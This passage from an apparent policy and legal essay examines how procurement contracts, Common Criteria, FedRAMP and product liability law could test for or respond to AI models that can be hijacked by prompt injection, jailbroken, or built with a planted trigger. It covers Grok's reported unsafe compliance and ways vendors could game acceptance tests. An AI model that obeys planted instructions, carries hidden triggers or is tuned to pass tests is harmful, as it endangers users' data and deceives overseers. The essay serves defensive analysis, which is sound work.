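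The requirement to consider less intrusive measures is another obstacle. For the hijacked agent, an obvious measure is to stop it from sending files to outsiders. With a planted trigger, tighter permissions would limit the damage but leave a hostile supplier in place. But the requirement may be weaker in practice than it looks. The majority allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor, and an agency with thousands of persuadable agents might claim the same latitude.

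An agency would rarely need a supply-chain risk designation just to get a model that is less easily fooled. It can write that requirement into a contract or buy a different model, without declaring anyone a threat to national security.

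## What government buyers can require, test and reject

If a city's contract calls for fire hoses that hold a certain pressure, and a hose bursts below it, the city can send the hose back without proving in court that it was dangerously designed. An agency can likewise reject a model that fails a contract requirement, without calling persuadability a defect or a vulnerability. The hard part is writing a requirement for a model that somebody can test.

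### How a buyer rejects a product

A contract's specification sets out what the product must do. In an acceptance test, the buyer checks the delivered product against the specification before agreeing to keep it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every American state has adopted, a buyer can generally reject goods that fail "in any respect" to match the contract. Federal agencies buy under their own rules, but their standard terms for commercial products similarly let them test what the contractor delivers and demand repair or replacement at no extra cost. Once an agency has accepted a product, its position is weaker, and it may have to show that the fault was hidden or that the contractor lied.

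Models fit this procedure less well than hoses do. A vendor may replace the model behind a subscription every few months, so a test passed in March is weak evidence about the version in use in September. Vendors also cannot meet a standard of perfection. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards (GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025)). A contract that forbade any successful attack would exclude every honest bidder, while one that required "reasonable resistance to manipulation" would leave both sides arguing about what is reasonable. Setting a maximum failure rate under stated conditions avoids both problems.

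### A sample requirement

For the hijacked-agent case, an agency might write something like this:

A contract can require an independent tester to examine the complete agent, with the permissions and filters that agency staff will use. The tester writes 100 scenarios and keeps them secret. Each gives the agent an ordinary office task and a document from an outsider that contains an order to send files away, delete records or deceive the user. The tester may rewrite this planted order up to 150 times in each scenario, learning from every failure. To pass, the agent must carry out the planted order in no more than five scenarios and complete at least 95 of 100 similar tasks that contain no planted order. The contractor must give the agency 30 days' access to any new model, and notice of any change to filters, permissions or standing instructions. The tester repeats the test with new scenarios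 before any of these changes takes effect. If the agent fails, the agency may reject the new version, keep the old one, or stop paying until a version passes.

The numbers are illustrative, and an agency should run a trial before choosing its own. With the outer defences off, AI attackers succeeded against Google's strongest model in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries, so a vendor relying on the model alone might well fail. The tester examines the complete agent because a vendor could still pass by stopping it from sending files to strangers.

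With a hundred scenarios, luck can affect whether an agent passes. If the results are independent, an agent that gives way in 10% of such scenarios in the long run would pass about 6% of the time, and an agent whose true rate is exactly 5% would fail about 38% of the time. Using more scenarios would reduce both errors but make the test more expensive.

A vendor could exploit the first error by resubmitting. If the vendor of the 10% agent submitted ten trivially different versions, each tested on new scenarios, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 45%. The contract therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or pool their results.

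Contractors can also cheat in less mathematical ways. If the tests run on the contractor's own servers, its engineers can record the scenarios and train the agent on them. New scenarios prevent this only if they are more than rewordings of the old ones. A filter could also learn to recognise the tester's account. Unless the tester also counts interruptions, an agent might satisfy items 4 and 5 by asking the user to confirm every outgoing message, which would train users to click "yes" without reading.

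The agency can also cheat, because officials who want to leave a contract could hire a much better attacker than both sides had in mind. CAISI's tests showed how much that alone can raise the failure rate. A fair contract would specify the attacker's budget and tools, and how to update them.

For the two chatbot cases, the tester would need to try long conversations as well as single requests, and the parties would have to agree beforehand on what counts as forbidden help. Usable instructions for a poisoning should count for more than a rude answer. Test scenarios are little use against the planted trigger, so in the contract the buyer can only demand information about where the model came from and a promise that it contains no hidden functions. The buyer doesn't need to set a success rate for the coding error, because the specification can require that one patient never sees another's records.

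### What federal rules now provide

Two memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) govern how agencies use and buy AI. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*, summarises them as requiring risk-based review of "high-impact" AI, testing before deployment, continuous monitoring, and termination when risks "cannot be mitigated". The agency chooses the test and sets the pass mark. An AI assistant that sorts office email may not count as high-impact, even if it can open thousands of files.

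The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has gone further with a standard clause for buying language models. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the clause around the end of September, with effect from 19 October. GSA issued it through a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, and it overrides any conflicting terms of service.

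The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is no longer current, but it is useful for comparison.

| Subject | March draft | Clause in force since October |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | For "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors", with benchmarks the government need not disclose | Automated assessments of the same matters |
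| Suspension | "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed" | "at any time" |
| Weakened safeguards | Notice within seven days of a change that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" affecting lawful use or output quality | Notice within seven days of a material change that decreases them |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | The contractor pays reasonable costs if it broke the "Unbiased AI Principles" | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

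The March draft contained neither "prompt injection" nor "jailbreak", and its only use of "manipulate" concerned a model that slants its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". The clause in force can still cover persuadability, because "safety" and "other factors determined by the Government" are broad enough to include an attack success rate. An agency that dislikes the result can suspend the model without proving a breach. To end the contract for cause and recover money over that result, it must prove a breach, so the contract has to state a maximum attack success rate.

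The duty to give notice also has a gap, because it applies only when a change weakens the safeguards. If someone invents a better attack on an unchanged model, the safeguards become less effective, but the contractor has no change to report. Retesting at fixed intervals, as well as after each update, would catch this.

*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports a complaint about vagueness elsewhere in the clause. Corynne McSherry, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and asked for requirements that contractors can understand. The same complaint applies to "safety", because officials could use an undefined safety test to punish a vendor they dislike or excuse one they favour.

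The March draft also barred a model from refusing work because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Under that rule, a trained refusal might have put the contractor in breach, at least when an official's request was lawful. Refusing an order in a stranger's email would not have conflicted with the rule, because the agency itself wants that order ignored. A contract that demands both fewer refusals and more resistance to persuasion therefore has to specify whose instructions the model should resist.

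Congress has addressed persuadability more directly in section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to adopt an AI security policy covering threats including prompt injection and jailbreaks. The next section calls for security requirements for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. Both sections are instructions to the department, so they don't bind a vendor until the requirements are written into its contract.

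Other rules select models by origin. The same act bars DeepSeek's products from Pentagon systems by name rather than through a test. GSA's March draft would have allowed only American AI. Under the clause in force, a contractor doesn't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights, but the exception doesn't cover models with only published weights. This distinction makes some sense for the planted trigger, since outsiders can inspect the training data for signs of tampering. It matters little for the hijacked agent, because a fully open American model may be just as easy to fool as a Chinese one.

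### Grok passes a review and then worries the reviewers

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In July 2025 it praised Hitler on the social network X, and Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". The same month xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

GSA's safety team then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, trying to reproduce the reported problems and find their cause. Based on the results, GSA's data office decided in September that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. GSA offered it for 42 cents per agency until March 2027.

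Other officials had doubts about Grok. The fullest account is the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), published on 27 February and based largely on unnamed sources. It reports that a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024 found security concerns with Grok that did not apply to other models, including Claude. A GSA team studying AI later sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety. The team wrote that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to edge cases.

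"Unguarded" presumably means without the extra instructions and filters a deployer would normally add. CyberScoop reported that in a test by the security company SplxAI, Grok 4 without added guardrails obeyed hostile instructions in more than 99% of prompt injection attacks. It scored 0.3% for security, compared with 33% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. SplxAI sells protection against such attacks, but even allowing for that, the result is very poor and suggests that guardrails might have to make a large difference. The test doesn't show how a guarded version would behave in an agency, but an acceptance test of the complete agent would.

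Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, answered that the agency had rigorously evaluated Grok and "followed established procedures". He said GSA stood by its decision "to keep it on schedule", apparently meaning its list of products that agencies may buy. Yet while offering Grok to other agencies, GSA had kept it off USAi, its own platform where federal employees try out models, largely because of safety concerns. Officials had told staff to put xAI's logo on the site, where it appeared without the model.

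The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had circulated memos about Grok's safety. Johnson resigned in February, partly because he was concerned that safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's sources. Later that month, the Pentagon agreed to let Grok into classified systems. The agencies had issued their warnings before that agreement, according to the opening of the Journal's article, quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI a "national champion" and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok. xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic refused.

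Not all of the concerns were about persuadability. People who reviewed Grok told the Journal that it was unusually susceptible to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from or relies on. Officials found Grok good at playing an enemy in war games, so a model unsuitable for handling secret files may still suit another government task.

In a letter on 15 March, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Secretary Pete Hegseth whether his department had put Grok through any test and evaluation process, as she said was typical of its other purchases. She also asked what safeguards would stop Grok from leaking military information (Warren, 2026).

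J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen called for the federal government to suspend its use of Grok after the model produced sexualised images of women and children in the winter of 2025–26. Branch argues in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that users' ability to induce Grok to make such images "is itself a governance failure", whether or not a particular image is illegal. OMB's guidance already lets agencies suspend a system when new evidence changes the risk, and Branch describes a pause as ordinary risk management that presumes no wrongdoing. Branch responds to the objection that every model has flaws by arguing that the risks of other models don't excuse Grok's failures.

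Read literally, this argument treats any possibility of inducing a model to misbehave as a failure. Given GAO's finding, agencies would then have to suspend every model. Branch is more persuasive when describing safeguards that users can "predictably" bypass in high-risk settings after years of warnings. But "predictably" is a matter of degree, so an agency has to decide how often is too often, and comparing models is one sensible way to do that. For images of child abuse, an agency might set a maximum bypass rate close to zero and test with far more attempts than for milder harms.

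GSA and Pentagon officials could have waived a written maximum, but they would have had to sign a waiver instead of pointing to established procedures. Money would have given them little leverage. If an officer added the new clause to a 42-cent order, the cap on the cost of removing Grok would be about ten cents, so the right to suspend use is worth far more to such a buyer.

### When a claim of robustness is a false claim

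Under the False Claims Act, a vendor that knowingly makes a false statement about a model's resistance to persuasion to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not an honest mistake. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, which gives engineers who have seen the real test results a reason to come forward.

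The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against weak product security. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold agencies machines whose software had security vulnerabilities. The department alleged that Illumina lacked an adequate product security programme and had falsely represented that its software met cybersecurity standards, including ISO and NIST standards. In the department's view, the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. A former Illumina manager brought the case and received $1.9 million. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true or whether the department's legal theory was sound.

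The same theory could apply to a persuadable model that no attacker has yet hijacked. The simplest case is a vendor that certifies a passing score after secretly training on the test scenarios. A vendor might also report an accurate, low success rate per attempt while hiding how often attackers succeed after repeated attempts. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a misleading half-truth in a claim for payment can be a basis for liability. A vendor that loosens its filters without giving the seven-day notice and keeps sending invoices would also risk liability.

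A vendor that honestly reports "4% on this test, on this date" makes no claim about future attackers, so the report stays true even if someone later invents a better attack. "Our agent cannot be hijacked" is a much riskier statement for the vendor to sign, although it might argue that no informed buyer would take it literally.

Materiality may be the harder element to prove. Under *Escobar*, if the government pays in full while actually knowing that the contractor has broken a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement is not material. An agency that keeps buying a model after its own staff report unsafe compliance would struggle to show that a promise of robustness had influenced its decision to pay. If it had set a maximum rate of unsafe compliance and rejected versions that exceeded it, the record of those rejections would be good evidence that the promise mattered.

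## What Common Criteria and FedRAMP examine

An agency that can't test a model itself may rely on a certificate from someone who has already examined it. Two certification schemes matter most to American government buyers. Under Common Criteria, an international standard, a laboratory examines one version of a product against a written list of security claims. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of GSA, covers cloud services. Both schemes are older than general-purpose AI models, and a model that strangers can easily hijack could hold either certificate.

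### What a Common Criteria laboratory examines

Under Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the vendor first chooses what the laboratory will examine, known as the target of evaluation. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 15408-1* summarises the standard's vocabulary. In the hijacked-agent case, the target could be the complete agent, with its model, filters and permissions, or only the software that logs employees in.

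The vendor then writes a security target, a document that lists the threats the product faces and the functions that counter them. For common types of product, such as firewalls, a government or an industry group may have published a protection profile, a standard set of claims for every product of that type. TrustAtlas' *Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408)* explains that a laboratory can work from either document, and that the result is an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. Most commercial products for businesses fall between EAL2 and EAL4. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the claims more thoroughly, not that the vendor claimed more.

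Suppose a vendor claims that its office agent never sends a file outside the company without the user's approval. Ordinary software around the model can enforce this rule, and a laboratory can read the code and try to bypass the rule. The result doesn't depend on whether a planted email fools the model. If the vendor claims instead that the model ignores instructions in incoming documents, the laboratory has to test the model's own resistance and decide how much is enough.

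### Rating an attack by the effort it takes

Common Criteria evaluators estimate how much effort a successful attack requires by scoring it on five factors and adding up the points. The total for the easiest successful attack determines which of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the product can pass.

The current manual is Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), and ISO (2026) published a new edition of its own version in May. The points below are the general ones from the older version 3.1, which certifiers accept for some new evaluations until the end of 2026, according to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a guide from the evaluation laboratory atsec. An evaluator using a newer edition would take the points from that edition.

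| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Access | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; custom-built 7; several custom-built kinds 9 |

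| Total | Attacker the product withstands | Highest level it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | None that the scheme rates | None |
| 10–13 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose a vendor claims that its chatbot refuses to help with crimes. A user with no training spends an afternoon on a home computer trying tricks from social media, and one of them works. The attack scores zero on every factor, so the chatbot fails all five levels.

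Now suppose that the easiest attack takes a team of experts in different fields two months, using public information, an ordinary account and standard computers. The time is worth 7 points and the expertise 8, for a total of 15. The chatbot passes AVA_VAN.3 and fails the two levels above it. EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3 and EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4, so the chatbot could still be certified at EAL4 but not at EAL5. If all the team's members had the same speciality, their expertise would be worth only 6 points, the total would drop to 13, and the chatbot would fail AVA_VAN.3 as well.

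Published attacks on real models score far below either total. AISI's experts needed about six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. If they used public knowledge and ordinary access, their attack scores 6, all for expertise, and the model fails even the lowest level. The improvement that Davies reported for some models, from ten minutes to seven hours, adds no points, because the table gives none for time when an attack takes less than a day. A vendor could fairly object that seven hours of expert work would stop most people who want forbidden help. The table suits products such as smart cards and firewalls, whose attackers may be prepared to spend months.

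The vendor could raise the model's score by suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests. An evaluator might then rate access as moderate, which would add 4 points to the 6 and lift the model to AVA_VAN.2. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit attackers this way, because they can practise on their own copies.

By contrast, if the team of experts posts the wording of its jailbreak online, a layman can copy it in a minute, and the score falls from 15 to zero even though the model has not changed.

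### Where the method fits badly

The table has no row for the chance that an attack works. This matters less when each attempt is slow or expensive, as it may be with a chip the attacker has to take apart. Attempts against a model are fast and cheap, so an evaluator who stopped after 20 could pass a product that an attacker would break the same day. A careful evaluator would choose the number of attempts in advance and report the success rate, but the table doesn't set an acceptable rate.

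This problem looks solvable. Fingerprint readers also accept the wrong finger occasionally, and evaluators handle this by measuring error rates. A protection profile for agents could set a maximum error rate under a stated attack, as a contract can.

Common Criteria is harder to apply to models that change often. The laboratory examines a particular version, and its conclusions don't automatically extend to the next one. A vendor may replace a model several times during a thorough evaluation. Common Criteria's optional flaw remediation requirements cover how a vendor receives reports and distributes corrections. They could show that a vendor responds to hijacking reports, but they don't measure how easy its new model is to hijack.

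Attackers' capabilities also change while the certified version stays the same. An attack that might have needed an expert in 2025 no longer earns any points for expertise if a layman can now have an AI agent find it overnight. A certificate for a model therefore needs a date, just as an attack success rate does.

The greatest limitation for a buyer is that the vendor chooses which claims to have evaluated. Unless the buyer insists on a suitable protection profile, a vendor can get a valid certificate for an agent's login screen and encryption without claiming anything about planted emails. Similarly, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 under a protection profile that assumed its users weren't hostile.

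The chosen level limits the testing further. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators don't have to test potential weaknesses that would take more effort to exploit than the level assumes. A laboratory working at AVA_VAN.2 could therefore leave the two-month jailbreak untested. Its evaluators would search public vulnerability databases, and repeat the search if 30 days or more had passed before they finished the final report. But most vendors keep jailbreaks out of those databases, so even a recent search could miss a method widely shared on social media.

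No adopted protection profile seems to exist for general models. Speakers at the ICCC, an international conference on Common Criteria, have proposed a modular profile for machine-learning systems. They say their approach relies more on established methods of vulnerability analysis than evaluations that concentrate on exploiting the model itself. It could work well for the hijacked agent, where permissions matter as much as the model, but it offers less for a chatbot whose only output is text.

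### What FedRAMP assesses

FedRAMP began in 2011 so that each agency wouldn't have to examine the same cloud service from scratch. According to OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, FedRAMP works with agencies and outside assessors to check services against a common baseline of security controls. Officials at each agency then use the results to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since a certified service can still be wrong for a particular agency.

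The controls come from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards ranging from passwords to staff training. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* lists 156 controls in FedRAMP's 2023 baseline for low-risk services, 323 for moderate-risk services and 410 for high-risk ones, although FedRAMP has since revised the baselines. Some of the controls are relevant to persuadability. For example, AC-6 requires least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its task needs. SI-10 covers checks on the input a system receives, but these do little for an assistant that has to read strangers' email.

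FedRAMP now has two types of certification. The older one, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans, while 20x, launched in 2025, relies on measured outcomes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP prefers 20x and will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027.

A 20x assessment uses the 46 outcomes listed in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), none of which mentions AI, prompt injection or jailbreaks. One indicator requires measures to ensure that each user or device "can only access the resources they need". An office agent can satisfy this and still be hijacked, because it needs to open the same files as the employee it works for. Another requires limits on outgoing network traffic. That would block some leaks, but an agent that sends email must be allowed some outgoing traffic.

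A third indicator calls for cryptographic checks that software is intact. Such a check can confirm that the deployer is running exactly the model the supplier released. If the supplier planted the trigger during training, the check would not detect it, because the released model would already contain it.

The assessor also needs to know which parts of a service to examine. Under the older process, the provider drew an authorisation boundary, a line on a diagram around everything the assessment covered. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the provider to include everything likely to handle federal customers' data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that reads an agency's documents falls within that scope.

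Many agents, however, contain parts from several companies. If a deployer rents its model from a developer whose service lies partly outside the assessment, the model counts as a third-party resource. The deployer must then document how and why it uses the model and how it limits possible damage, a much weaker requirement than an attack test. Software that agencies install on their own computers is outside FedRAMP unless the provider shares responsibility for running it. A FedRAMP assessment could therefore cover the model that chooses a programming agent's commands but not the program that executes them on an employee's laptop. A buyer worried about hijacking needs to test the two together.

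### The vulnerability rules of 2026

FedRAMP's older monitoring guidance focused on the kind of weaknesses that receive CVE numbers. Its broader replacement, *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), requires 20x providers to look for weaknesses by every suitable means, including bug bounties and attack tests, and expressly doesn't limit the search to traditional scanning. The new rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

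For its definition of a vulnerability, FedRAMP (2026) borrows the one in the U.S. Code, which turns on the defeat of a security control. It adds a list of examples that ends with all other potential weaknesses in protection, "intentional or unintentional". The hijacked agent and the clinic's missing check therefore qualify, as they did under the statute. The added words help with the planted trigger, since they rule out any argument that a deliberate weakness is a feature. (A supplier who planted the trigger is unlikely to report it, of course.)

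Providers must then decide whether each vulnerability is "likely exploitable". One condition is that an attacker who knew about it would probably gain access or cause some other harm "within the cloud service offering". A planted email that steals files meets this condition if it works often enough. The harm to the burglary victim in the criminal-help case and to the distressed user in the self-harm case occurs outside the service. This limit is sensible because FedRAMP's purpose is to protect government data and the systems that hold it, but it means FedRAMP doesn't examine either chatbot case.

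FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) also requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence to the contrary. A provider therefore can't easily dismiss a planted email just because it seldom works.

The next step is to ask whether text or data from the public internet can trigger the weakness. FedRAMP's example is SQL injection, where a database with no internet connection is still exposed if an application passes it a stranger's input. An office agent that reads outside email is exposed in the same way. But FedRAMP lets providers stop treating a weakness as internet-reachable once they filter out the input that triggers it. A filter can block all such input for some software flaws, but usually not for prompt injection, as Anthropic's results with its own safeguards showed. A provider with a mediocre filter might therefore stop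 treating the weakness as internet-reachable when outside input could still trigger it.

Finally, the provider rates the possible harm to agencies from N1 to N5. The rating affects how quickly it should act:

| Possible result of a hijacked agent | Rating | Time allowed for a Class B service |
|---|---|---|
| A very small amount of one agency's data leaks | N2 | 96 days |
| Large amounts of one agency's data leak | N3 | 32 days |
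| Large amounts of data leak at several agencies | N4 | 8 days |
| Most of the data leaks at several agencies | N5 | 4 days |

These deadlines are recommendations for likely exploitable weaknesses that are reachable from the internet. (FedRAMP's classes run from A to D, with D giving agencies the most assurance.) A provider can meet them by lowering a weakness's rating without removing the weakness. This suits persuadability, because a provider can withdraw an agent's permission to send files far sooner than it can retrain the model. FedRAMP also encourages providers to group related weaknesses, so different wordings of the same attack can share one entry.

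A provider must label a weakness an accepted vulnerability, and explain why, if it hasn't removed the weakness or reduced its likelihood or impact to a negligible level within 192 days. This may be the most accurate official category for the persuadability of an agent with broad permissions, because it is a known weakness that the provider can reduce but not eliminate. An agency would learn that the weakness exists, how serious the provider thinks it is and whether it is reachable from the internet, but the provider wouldn't have to report an attack success rate.

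The ratings depend largely on the provider's own judgement. FedRAMP advises agencies that, in most cases, they should review accepted vulnerabilities only if these are rated above N2, so a provider that rates persuadability at N2 may attract little attention. A provider that rates it at N4 may take on more work, because Class C and D providers should treat likely exploitable, internet-reachable weaknesses at that level as reportable incidents until they reduce them. This gives providers a reason to restrict an agent's permissions, but it also gives dishonest providers a reason to choose a lower rating. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgements about whether a weakness is exploitable will count against a provider's certification.

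### ChatGPT gets its certificate

In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced faster FedRAMP reviews for AI services that federal employees would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) published five criteria that a service had to meet to qualify. They concerned business features such as single sign-on, separating customers' data, demand from agencies, availability through GSA, and the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months. None concerned resistance to prompt injection or jailbreaks. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list.

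On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI described months of work on security indicators, evidence and reviews, but didn't mention attacks on the models. The assessors may still have tried some, but the public can't tell from the announcement. Agencies can ask to see the full evidence.

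FedRAMP requires penetration tests, in which testers try to attack the cloud service. Its guidance refers testers to NIST's general publications on security testing and cloud computing, including a testing guide from 2008. An experienced tester might well include prompt injection today, but a certificate doesn't show whether the tester tried it or for how long.

The authorised service included GPT-5.5, which AISI's experts jailbroke that same month. The two findings are compatible because the FedRAMP assessment concerned how OpenAI protects the government's data. An official would have been wrong to treat the authorisation as evidence that GPT-5.5 would resist persuasion.

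### New models under an existing certificate

FedRAMP certifies a service that can change, which avoids the problem of certifying a frozen version. Its older process, described in *Significant Changes*, required an agency official to approve most significant changes beforehand, including adding a new model to an AI service. An assessor then tested the change and briefed the agency.

Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the provider categorizes each change itself. Adding a model to an approved AI service normally counts as an "adaptive" change, as long as it doesn't expose federal data to new services. The provider must notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing the change and include any new risks it has identified. Existing certificate holders must follow these rules from 1 January 2027.

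Under FedRAMP, a new AI capability that changes how a service affects federal data is a "transformative" change, and agencies get at least 30 business days' notice. Letting a chatbot send email for the first time would probably qualify, but replacing the model behind an agent that already sends email probably wouldn't, even though the new model could make the agent far easier to hijack.

FedRAMP has a good reason for the lighter rule, because agencies that had to approve every model would often be left with older ones, which may be easier to fool. The rules also recommend automatic vulnerability checks after significant changes, and a provider could include a standard set of hijacking attempts in those checks. These tests are optional for now, so an agency that wants a retest before each new model goes live has to require it in the contract.

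### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is working on a supplement that could fill part of the gap. An overlay adapts the controls in Special Publication 800-53 to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) lists five planned uses: assistants based on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The scope hasn't changed.)

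The consultant Abaya reports that the overlay for assistants is meant to address prompt injection and data leakage through prompts. But NIST's project page offers only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. The outline covers only predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications (NIST, 2026). The page does not yet include even drafts of the overlays for assistants and agents, which matter most for persuadability.

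A finished overlay could give assessors a shared checklist, with items such as whether an agent asks for approval before it sends files. FedRAMP or an agency would still have to require the overlay. NIST describes the overlays' aim as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, so they are unlikely to include much about a chatbot that explains how to commit a burglary.

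### What a certificate is evidence of

A Common Criteria certificate is good evidence about the claims in the security target, but only for the version the laboratory examined and at the level it tested. A buyer therefore needs to check whether the security target claims resistance to outside instructions. If it doesn't, the certificate gives no evidence either way about the model's persuadability.

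A FedRAMP certificate is evidence that a provider has working security processes for keeping logs, controlling accounts, looking for weaknesses and telling agencies about them. Assessors have to check FedRAMP's applicable rules one by one, so the certificate doesn't rest only on the provider's word. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* notes that FedRAMP's certification classes reflect the scope and depth of the assessment material and don't rank services by overall security.

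A vendor sued because its agent leaked a customer's files might cite its certificate as evidence that it took care. The certificate would help against a claim of poor logging or slow repairs, but much less against a claim that the agent obeyed strangers, unless the vendor could show that someone had tested for that.

FedRAMP records could also help the customer in a lawsuit against the vendor. If the vendor had listed the agent's persuadability as an accepted vulnerability, the entry would show that the vendor knew about the weakness, when it finished evaluating it and why it accepted it. The customer would first have to obtain the entry, since these reports go to FedRAMP and agencies, not the public. Vendors may also write vague entries to protect themselves from such lawsuits, which would make the entries less useful to agencies as well.

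Some newer schemes deal with AI directly. ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, developed from a British code of practice. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers readers to NIST's taxonomy of attacks and OWASP's lists, both of which cover prompt injection. A developer who follows the baseline has to consider such attacks, which the FedRAMP indicators don't expressly require. But the baseline mostly sets out good practice, so two developers could follow it and still sell models with very different attack success rates.

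The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These auditors can follow a company through several generations of models, which a Common Criteria laboratory can't easily do. The audits won't necessarily cover the companies that build agents on those models, even though the deployer usually decides whether an agent may send files to a stranger.

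## Design defect in American product liability law

An agency can write a robustness test into its contract, but most people harmed by a model have no chance to set such terms. A bereaved parent, or a patient whose records a hijacked agent sent to a stranger, would have to rely on tort law, under which courts award damages for wrongful injuries. The branch of tort law that covers makers and sellers of faulty products is called product liability. Each American state has its own version, but most recognise the same three kinds of defect.

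A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. A design defect is a fault in the plan, so every bottle has it. A warning defect is the lack of an adequate warning that would have made the product reasonably safe. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under its rules, the maker of the cracked bottle is liable however careful it was. For a design or warning defect, the plaintiff has to show that the maker could reasonably have done better.

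Persuadability is a question of design and warning because every copy of a model has the same weights and is equally easy to persuade. If one user in a hundred gets a forbidden answer, the likely reason is chance or wording rather than a faulty copy. A plaintiff might argue that a chatbot that breaks its developer's published rules "departs from its intended design", the Restatement's description of a manufacturing defect, and so avoid having to prove that a safer design existed. This argument probably fails because the published rules are a goal that every copy falls short of in the same way. The planted trigger is different if a reseller added the secret phrase, because the altered copies no longer match the developer's design.

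### Whether a chatbot is a product

Vendors have a more basic defence, which is that a chatbot isn't a product at all. If it is one, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a well-developed body of law applies that some would call "highly punitive". The Dispatch explains that a defendant can usually defeat a negligence claim by proving that it took reasonable steps, while product liability is "strict", so the defendant's efforts make no difference. (For design claims the gap is narrower than this suggests, because a court that compares a product with a safer alternative is asking something close to whether the maker acted reasonably.)

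The Restatement defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption. It also includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Software is an awkward fit for this definition, and words are a worse one. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products, even when a plaintiff blamed a video game or *Dungeons and Dragons* for a death.

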